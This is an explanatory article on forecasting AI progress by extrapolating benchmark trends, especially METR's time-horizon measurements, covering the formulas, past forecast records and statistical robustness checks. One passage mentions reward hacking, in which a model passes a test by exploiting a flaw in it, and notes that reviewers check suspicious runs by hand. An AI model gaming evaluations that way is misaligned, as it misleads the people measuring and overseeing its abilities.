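# The limits of forecasting AI progress from past benchmark scores

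## What does it mean to extrapolate a benchmark trend?

Extrapolating a benchmark trend means fitting a curve to AI models' past test results and extending it to future dates. Forecasters do this to estimate when AI systems will manage something they cannot yet do, such as finishing a software project that would take a person a month. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The tasks may be mathematics problems, bugs from real software projects or questions about images, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right.

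Most forecasts of this kind use only frontier models, the most capable ones when they came out. Companies also release small, cheap models, and a low score from one of those does not mean the field has gone backwards.

Once the best models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores bunch together near the maximum and no longer show which model is better. Researchers call this saturation. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from interactive puzzles. A slightly better model and a vastly better one would now get almost the same score on either test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) observed that individual benchmarks were saturating more and more quickly, which leaves forecasters with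 short runs of usable results.

### What a score depends on

A benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, and a change in conditions, such as a new version of the benchmark, can change the score considerably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, rates models by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-rated OpenAI's GPT-5 on a revised set of tasks, and the figure for the same model rose from 138 minutes to 214.

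A model's score also depends on the software around it. A language model only produces text, so testers use a program called a scaffold, or harness, to pass its commands to a computer and return the results. When METR ran the same tasks on its older and newer testing software, OpenAI's o3 scored 94 minutes on the old and 78 on the new. The drop in o3's task scores was statistically significant, and METR concluded that the model had performed slightly better with the old scaffold. Some testers therefore name the scaffold along with the score. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 67 points on an index of coding tasks when running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while the rival Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

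A benchmark score can also depend on the computing budget. Current models can reason for longer or shorter periods before they answer, and Artificial Analysis labels results with effort settings such as "xhigh" and "max". METR caps the text and time a model may use on each run, then checks whether the cap was too tight. In the 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues calculated that more than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have earned for the same task, so there was room to spend more and perhaps score higher.

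Finally, someone has to decide what counts as success. Kwa and colleagues scored each run as pass or fail and found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle tasks of 59 minutes. When they gave partial credit instead, the figure rose to nearly two hours. They thought the higher figure was an overstatement, because getting half marks on most tasks is easier than matching a human half the time. Some scores also depend on human judgement. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the test, and then decide the final score by hand.

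A chart of benchmark scores over several years can reflect both progress in models and changes in how they were tested. Two scores on the chart are comparable only to the extent that the testers kept the testing conditions the same or corrected for the differences.

### From scores to a date

A forecaster gets from past scores to a future date in four steps. The first is to choose an indicator, the number whose growth the forecast will follow. The simplest candidate is the percentage score on one benchmark, but it cannot pass 100. Epoch AI, a research institute, instead combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The choice of indicator can change which model leads, even among models on the market at the same time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable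 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering benchmarks alone.

The next choice is the scale of the vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, a quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms an ever steeper curve, with the early values crowded near the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling takes up the same height, whether from 5 minutes to 10 or from 5 hours to 10, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line that is easy to fit and extend. Extending that line assumes that the quantity will keep multiplying at the same rate.

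The forecaster then plots each model's value against its release date and fits a curve, usually by least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The release date stands in for whatever made newer models better, such as improved training methods and more computing power. According to Kwa and colleagues, the computing power used to train the leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to early 2025. Extending the curve means assuming that such improvements, or good substitutes for them, will continue at the same pace.

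The last step is to pick a threshold and solve for the date when the extended line crosses it. The threshold should represent something people care about. Kwa and colleagues chose tasks that take a person one month, which they counted as 167 working hours. New employees finish onboarding and start producing value after roughly a month, so an AI that can do month-long tasks might pick up the background knowledge of a job as an employee does. They also relied on researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month would beat humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries.

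### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues proposed measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. They wanted a single number that could compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1. No ordinary benchmark can do this, because the weak model fails everything on a hard test and the strong one passes everything on an easy test.

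Their study used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person from one minute to around 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, rated at eight hours each. The researchers wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script.

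METR measured how long the tasks take using more than 800 attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. Most of these people were outside professionals with an average of about five years' experience; METR's own staff timed the very short tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers had no successful attempt, so they estimated the time. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

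For every model separately, the researchers fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes the task, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the model's record of passes and failures. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. The expression is positive for shorter tasks, which raises p above one half, and negative for longer ones, which lowers it below one half.

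For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which makes β roughly 1 with natural logarithms. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so if the predicted chance of success rises to 80% on tasks a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, it must fall to 20% on tasks four times as long, here a little under four hours. The formula produces this symmetry regardless of how the model actually performs on four-hour tasks. In a note on the method's limits published by METR (2026), one of the study's lead authors pointed out that a model that improves on long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers.

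The formula makes a larger assumption, that human working time is a good measure of how hard a task is for AI. This is broadly true. In the original study, success averaged over all models tracked the logarithm of human time with a correlation of 0.91. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that difficulty for AI barely increases between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

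A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often misread it as the time the AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks near the horizon can be very different. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

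With a horizon for each of 11 frontier models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

log h = a + b × d

In this equation, d is the model's release date, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope. The horizon's doubling time is D = log 2 / b. Kwa and colleagues found it to be 212 days, or about seven months. METR has continued to measure new models, using a larger set of tasks since January 2026. Its most recent update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026).

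### Working out a date

If the horizon doubles every D months, then after T months it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power T/D. Setting the grown horizon equal to the target and solving for T gives

T = D × log₂(target / current)

where log₂ of a number is how many doublings it takes to get there from 1.

METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error. The target of 167 hours is 34.7 times as long, and log₂(34.7) is 5.1, so the horizon has to double 5.1 times. If it doubles every seven months, the long-run rate for 2019 to 2025, it will reach the target in about 36 months, in late 2028. If it doubles every four months, it will take about 20 months, until the summer of 2027. The four-month rate is close to the 131 days that METR measured on its revised tasks for models released since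 2023.

The doubling time alone makes more than a year of difference here, and the starting point matters much less. Kwa and colleagues observed the same thing in their own example, which started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one month of work was then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would come one doubling, or 0.6 years, later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

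Definitions can also change the forecast. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an early-2026 explainer for policymakers, foxphilip cites a seven-month doubling time and expects month-long tasks to come within reach in 2029. But doubling every seven months from the 12 hours the explainer gives for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, leads to 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, in spring 2028. The 2029 date follows if a month means about 730 clock hours, or if the date is read off the long-run trend line, which recent models lie above. Either approach is defensible, but a published date means little unless the forecaster states what counts as a month and where the calculation starts.

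The formula can also be used to predict the horizon on a given date. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes one such forecast from January 2026. A horizon of five hours at the end of 2025, growing at the long-run pace, would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, but by March considered that much too low.

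The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are uncertain, and so is the assumption that the doubling time will hold. The current horizon and the doubling time both come from a measurement base, which consists of the tasks, human reference times, test conditions and results behind the fitted line. Such a base is fragile when its observations are few, noisy, changing or dependent on each other.

METR's data have had each of these weaknesses to some degree. At first, Kwa and colleagues had only nine models, all from 2023 and 2024. Adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an estimated doubling time of about six months, but the 2024 models alone gave three. The researchers judged this too little data for a robust extrapolation, so they wrote the very short tasks to test GPT-2 and extend the series back to 2019. The human times are noisy because some are based on a few attempts or on an estimate. In *Robustness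 check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for this noise and found that it changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though individual horizons were less stable. METR also changed the tasks in January 2026, with the effect on GPT-5 already described.

Dependence is the least obvious of these weaknesses, and it is not always harmful. All the models face the same tasks, so a set of tasks that happens to suit AI raises every model's horizon. If it raises them all by the same factor, the trend line moves up but keeps its slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope, because stronger models' horizons are estimated from longer tasks. Testing more models on the same tasks would not reveal that error.

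## How well have extrapolated trends predicted AI progress so far?

Extending trends about a year ahead has usually given a fair idea of how far AI would get, and the forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high. The record is short, though, and most of the forecasts in it came from people who adjusted a trend rather than from a formula alone.

### The case for extending a trend

The best reason to extend a trend is that forecasters don't have to guess where the next improvement will come from. Nobody predicts the separate contributions of computing power, data and training methods well, but overestimating one and underestimating another can cancel out in the total.

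In July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, forecast the best score a year later on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems. The forecast was based partly on the overall trend and partly on a list of likely improvements. As Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in*, the actual score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the forecast, so the forecast was only slightly high. But the reasoning missed two things. Steinhardt had forgotten that bigger models usually train on more data, which raises scores, and that the next record-holder might get less specialized mathematics training than the last one, which lowers them.

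Progress also looks close to linear on some scales. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) plotted two general measures of ability against release date and against the computing power used in training. In all four plots, a straight line through the frontier models accounted for more than 91% of the variation. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the trend, because the researchers counted a model as frontier only if no earlier or smaller one had beaten it, which makes rising scores almost inevitable.

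Trend lines also help forecasters avoid assuming that a hard test will stay hard. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what models could do.

### The MATH and MMLU forecasts of 2021

In August 2021, Steinhardt's group used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, to commission forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Each question carried a $5,000 prize pool. The forecasters could use any method, including trend extrapolation. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared their first set of predictions with the scores on June 30, 2022.

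The forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH. The best score was 6.9% when they made their predictions. Their central forecast was 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%, which they had not expected until about 2025. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they forecast 57.1% and models reached about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of their probability distributions. Progress on a video benchmark was also somewhat faster than forecast, but it was slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a model can still recognize images that someone has altered to fool it.

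The MATH result came from a single model, Google's Minerva, and Google published it on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so this one result changed the forecast of 12.7% from too high to too low.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which explains some of the overconfidence. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of MATH scores in 2026, and the score that models reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out a deeper problem, which was that forecasters had hardly any trend to extend. As far as the commenter recalled, the only MATH results available in 2021 were for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the forecast range should have been much wider. The commenter gave the example of LAMBADA,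 an older language benchmark on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction.

Forecasts made a year later, after Minerva's result was known, did better. Steinhardt's MMLU forecast for June 2023 was a little low, with the actual result falling at the 66th percentile of the forecast. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt across MATH and MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt had estimated would come from combining two already published methods.

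Recent data improve forecasts only if forecasters know about them. In a separate tournament in 2022, superforecasters, generalists with strong records in other fields, initially put their 95th percentile for MATH accuracy in 2024 at 55%. Models passed that score a year before the forecast date. Steinhardt attributes the low estimate to the forecasters having missed Minerva's results.

### Formulas against forecasters in 2025

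Pimpale and colleagues ran a cleaner test of extrapolation, because they wrote down the formulas and checked them on past data before using them. They compared six methods. Two of these predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute, using an S-shaped curve. The other four add a middle step. They first predict a general measure of ability, z, from the date (or from compute), and then the score from z:

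z = c × date + d

score = σ(e × z + f)

Here σ is again the logistic function, and c, d, e and f are fitted to the data. They tried two measures for z. One was the first principal component, the single number that best sums up a model's results on many benchmarks. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. On each of six benchmarks, they fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Using release date to predict the principal component, and that to predict benchmark scores, gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points on frontier models. Using Elo as the intermediate step gave 9.5 points, and predicting scores directly from release date gave 12.5. The worst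 method, which used compute to predict Elo and then Elo to predict scores, had an error of almost 20 points. They chose the date-and-Elo method for their real forecasts because nearly every frontier model has a public Elo rating.

A February 2025 paper forecast January 2026 scores on three benchmarks that test models as agents, which can run commands and work through a task in many steps. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench has machine learning research problems that METR also uses. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert's reference solution.

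They made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The lower forecasts, 54% for SWE-bench Verified and 55% for Cybench, assumed a simple scaffold, and the higher ones assumed the best publicly known scaffolds. The scaffold makes a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The higher forecasts are therefore the fair ones to compare with record scores. For RE-Bench, they made only the lower forecast because they had no data from strong scaffolds.

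AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, asked almost the same questions in a survey that ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* later compared their median answers with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast for January 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | Median forecaster, for the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Best score at the end of 2025 |
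|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula and the forecasters missed by almost the same amount and in the same direction on the first two benchmarks. Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified. The formula assumed that scores could reach 100%, but when Epoch AI pooled all its runs, only 87% of the problems had been solved by any model, so growth was likely to slow earlier than the formula predicted.

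The respondents and the formula both forecast scores on Cybench that were much too low, the respondents by 20 points and the formula by 16. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had given and found that many had based their forecasts on how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores on a hacking test. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed that developers had put little effort into scaffolds for Cybench, so the scores they were extending probably understated what the models could do.

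On RE-Bench, judgement was clearly more accurate than the formula. The formula had results for only eight models, and METR had not tried hard to get their best performance, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that their estimate might be too low. Unlike a fitted curve, a person can allow for a known bias like this. The outcome is a little uncertain because it is the result for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems.

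Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach certain scores, with 95% intervals. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score about a year early, within the interval, but an interval of nearly eight years rules out very little. Their intervals for reaching 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027 on SWE-bench Verified and from April 2026 to April 2029 on Cybench. No model had reached 90% on either benchmark by the end of 2025.

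Three benchmarks are too few to rank the two approaches. The formula also used a few weeks' more information, and many respondents were extending trends themselves. The survey covered two other benchmarks. The median forecast was 40% for FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 60% for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where the result was 72.6%. These forecasts were good, but the respondents were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

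Some well-informed people were too optimistic that year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, later wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 85% by the end of that August. A commenter on the 2025 forum thread *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that the best model was at 75%.

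### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

At the start of 2025, there was a reasonable argument that AI progress was about to outpace its earlier trend. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought this might bring 50% time horizons to eight hours by August. Greenblatt offered the figure as an example of very fast progress and gave no uncertainty interval.

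Extrapolating the trend predicted GPT-5's time horizon much better than hopes of a jump did. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives about 1 hour 40 minutes for August 2025, and a doubling time of four months gives about 2 hours 30 minutes. METR measured GPT-5, released that August, at 2 hours 17 minutes.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 20, 2025), Greenblatt wrote that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run, but that one unusually good model, o3, might account for the whole speed-up. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years and lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

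That forecast soon proved too low. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's revised figure of 214 minutes would have given about seven and a half hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was estimated at around 12 hours, although with very wide error bars. Greenblatt later raised the 15% to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

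Opus 4.6 also upset a forecast that Cotra had made less than two months earlier, on January 14, 2026. Cotra's median for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours. At a doubling time of seven months, going from Opus 4.5's five hours to 12 should have taken almost nine months, but Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

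Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and found the results on individual tasks more persuasive. METR estimated that 19 of the software tasks in its set would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months left in the year, it no longer seemed plausible that AI agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of it. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured.

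According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's November 20 update estimated that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. On this provisional result, Cotra's January median was too low, and the outcome was near the forecast's 80th percentile. The March revision looks too high so far, though Kinniment and colleagues caution that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

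A forecaster extrapolating METR's trend lines in January 2026 could have got very different answers, depending on which years the line covered. Starting from a time horizon of five hours in November 2025, the long-run doubling time of 212 days gives about 13 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. The doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 gives about 23 hours. METR had also calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which gives about 47 hours, the closest of the three. But choosing that line in January meant assuming that a short recent burst of faster growth would last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, equivalent to a doubling time of 3.6 months, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

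Cotra's predictions that were not based on a trend line also proved cautious. The January post named five tasks that AI would probably manage by the end of 2026 and five that it probably would not. Cotra reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. AI had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Cotra had thought likely, and had come close to producing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, which Cotra had thought unlikely. AI was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to suit AI.

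### Why this record may flatter trends

People forget trends that failed early. METR's chart is famous partly because the trend it shows continued, and charts of benchmarks on which models barely improve for two years don't become famous. Even careful records become less complete over time. Steinhardt's contest began with four benchmarks, but the second-year review covered only MATH and MMLU, chosen as the most notable. It left out adversarial CIFAR-10, the benchmark on which progress had been slower than forecast.

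This kind of forgetting can make trends look more reliable than they are and exaggerate how often forecasts are too low. An Open Philanthropy review of older predictions found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, such as computing power. The annual State of AI Report gives an idea of what a full record looks like, because it publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. It notes that most year-ahead predictions in the field are never checked. Of its own 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

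The tests also cover short periods. Some of the windows in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest lasted only two months, and the AI Digest survey covered forecasts about a year ahead. People use the same trends to date events several years away, and over that span a wrong growth rate causes a much larger error. Doubling times of 212 and 131 days lead to horizons that differ by a factor of about two after one year and about 19 after four. The uncertainty in a single measurement can be as large as the one-year difference. Even on METR's revised tasks, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. A year of accurate forecasts is therefore weak evidence about which growth rate will hold in the long run.

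The original METR trend can now be compared with about a year and a half of later results. Extending the line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 at the published doubling time of 212 days gives a time horizon of a little over six hours for September 2026. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is more than six times as high. Some of the gap comes from the revised tasks, which also raised GPT-5's horizon. Most of the rest comes from progress that was faster than the trend fitted to models going back to 2019.

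## How solid are the numbers behind a trend line?

The trend through METR's recent time horizons is based on a small set of tasks, with the fewest at the long end, which matters most for the newest models. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest takes a person one second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. Only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of these, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

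METR publishes its code and the outcomes of its runs, so several statisticians have redone the analysis. They mostly agree that the growth rate is more reliable than any single model's horizon, but they have found errors that could affect the growth rate too.

### Where the error bars come from

METR calculates a 95% interval for each horizon by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the same data. To build each resample, METR draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear several times and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. METR fits the success curve to each resample and records the resulting horizon. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

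METR samples whole families of tasks because tasks in the same family resemble each other, so 20 of them provide less information about a model than 20 unrelated tasks would. For the same reason, METR weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n when fitting the curve. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four tasks that are each the only one in their family.

Running a model on the same task again adds even less information, so eight attempts at one task are a poor substitute for more tasks. Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an AI passed either all of its attempts at a task or none of them. If the attempts had been independent, with success probabilities taken from the standard curve, the figure would have been about 60%.

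The table shows how the intervals have changed. The first three rows are from METR's January 2026 release, and the last is the estimate Cotra reported in March.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper bound divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
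| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 5.5 |

The upper bound for Opus 4.6 is so high because the model consistently fails so few of the tasks. Estimating the length at which success drops to 50% requires tasks on both sides of that point. Opus 4.6 solved most of the software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra notes that it solved four of them reliably. If a resample happens to leave out most of the remaining failures, the curve is still above 50% at the longest tasks and crosses that level only beyond them. The upper bound of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task in the set, so it comes from extrapolating the curve. Later results also make it hard to believe, since METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released seven months after Opus 4.6, was only about 40 hours.

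Even the narrower intervals leave considerable uncertainty. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's lead authors, could not say whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all the models face the same tasks, but Kwa saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

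By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, its results page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks that should take people far longer. For most of the year, then, the last points on the chart were the least certain. They also had a large influence on the trend, because ordinary least squares weights all measurements equally, however imprecise, and the points at either end of a line affect its slope the most.

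### How much the analysis itself matters

The bootstrap shows how much a horizon might change with a different sample of similar tasks. It assumes that the success curve has the right shape and that the human times are exact. Alexander Barry, a statistician, tested both assumptions in a sensitivity study that METR published in March 2026, soon after correcting a mistake in its calculations.

The mistake was a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting the quirks of a small data set. Here it made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks because they are easy for it, and a flatter curve falls from that high success rate to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. For a weak model, the flatter curve makes the horizon too short. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons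 of recent models by up to 20%.

The curve's shape causes a bigger problem. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The fitting method heavily penalizes confident errors. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a failure is 0.7 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. A few odd failures on easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one.

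Barry changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry then fitted 11 alternative models. Some used differently shaped curves, some assumed that even the best AI fails one trivial task in 200, and some used little more than a moving average. For recent AIs, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare them, Barry repeatedly left out one family of tasks and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI predicted best. METR's method estimates the steepness separately for each AI, which apparently adds more noise than information.

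The choice of tasks can matter just as much. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private so that their solutions don't end up in training data. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, whose machine learning problems are all public. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved, and it made large gains on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Barry thought the scores were probably genuine and that the result mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon.

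The human times also contain errors. Barry compared different people's times on the same task and estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Averaging four successful attempts reduces that factor to about 1.7. When METR has no usable human time, a researcher estimates the length instead, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. Almost all the longest tasks have lengths estimated this way.

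Random errors of this size make the strongest models look better than they are. A task can rank among the longest in the set because someone overestimated it, so the longest tasks are on average shorter than their labels. Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating that relationship back to zero noise. With this correction, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone.

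Those last two figures are rough. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes didn't change at all and sometimes more than doubled. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%. Even so, the same runs can reasonably give a horizon of 12 hours or of five, and five is at the bottom of METR's interval.

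Some other corrections would raise the horizons. METR averages only the successful human attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task may take longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler calculated that counting failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa defended leaving them out, saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Kwa added that using the ordinary mean instead of METR's geometric mean would make the human times about 25% longer, but that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would work faster than the people METR timed.

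### Errors in level and errors in slope

Many of these corrections matter less for a forecast than they do for the horizons. Suppose METR's human times are all wrong by the same factor, k. Every measured horizon is then k times the true one, and the trend line becomes

log(k × h) = (a + log k) + b × d

If every measured horizon is off by the same factor k, the error is one of level. It moves the line up or down by log k but doesn't change the slope b or the doubling time. If the true horizons are half as long as the measured ones, every predicted date becomes one doubling time later, which is a little over four months at METR's recent rate of 131 days.

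According to ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, if METR's timed workers were, as a group, as far from typical as one worker usually is from another, all the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That level error would move a forecast by about five months. Random errors in individual task times had much less effect, widening the intervals by only 14%. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis.

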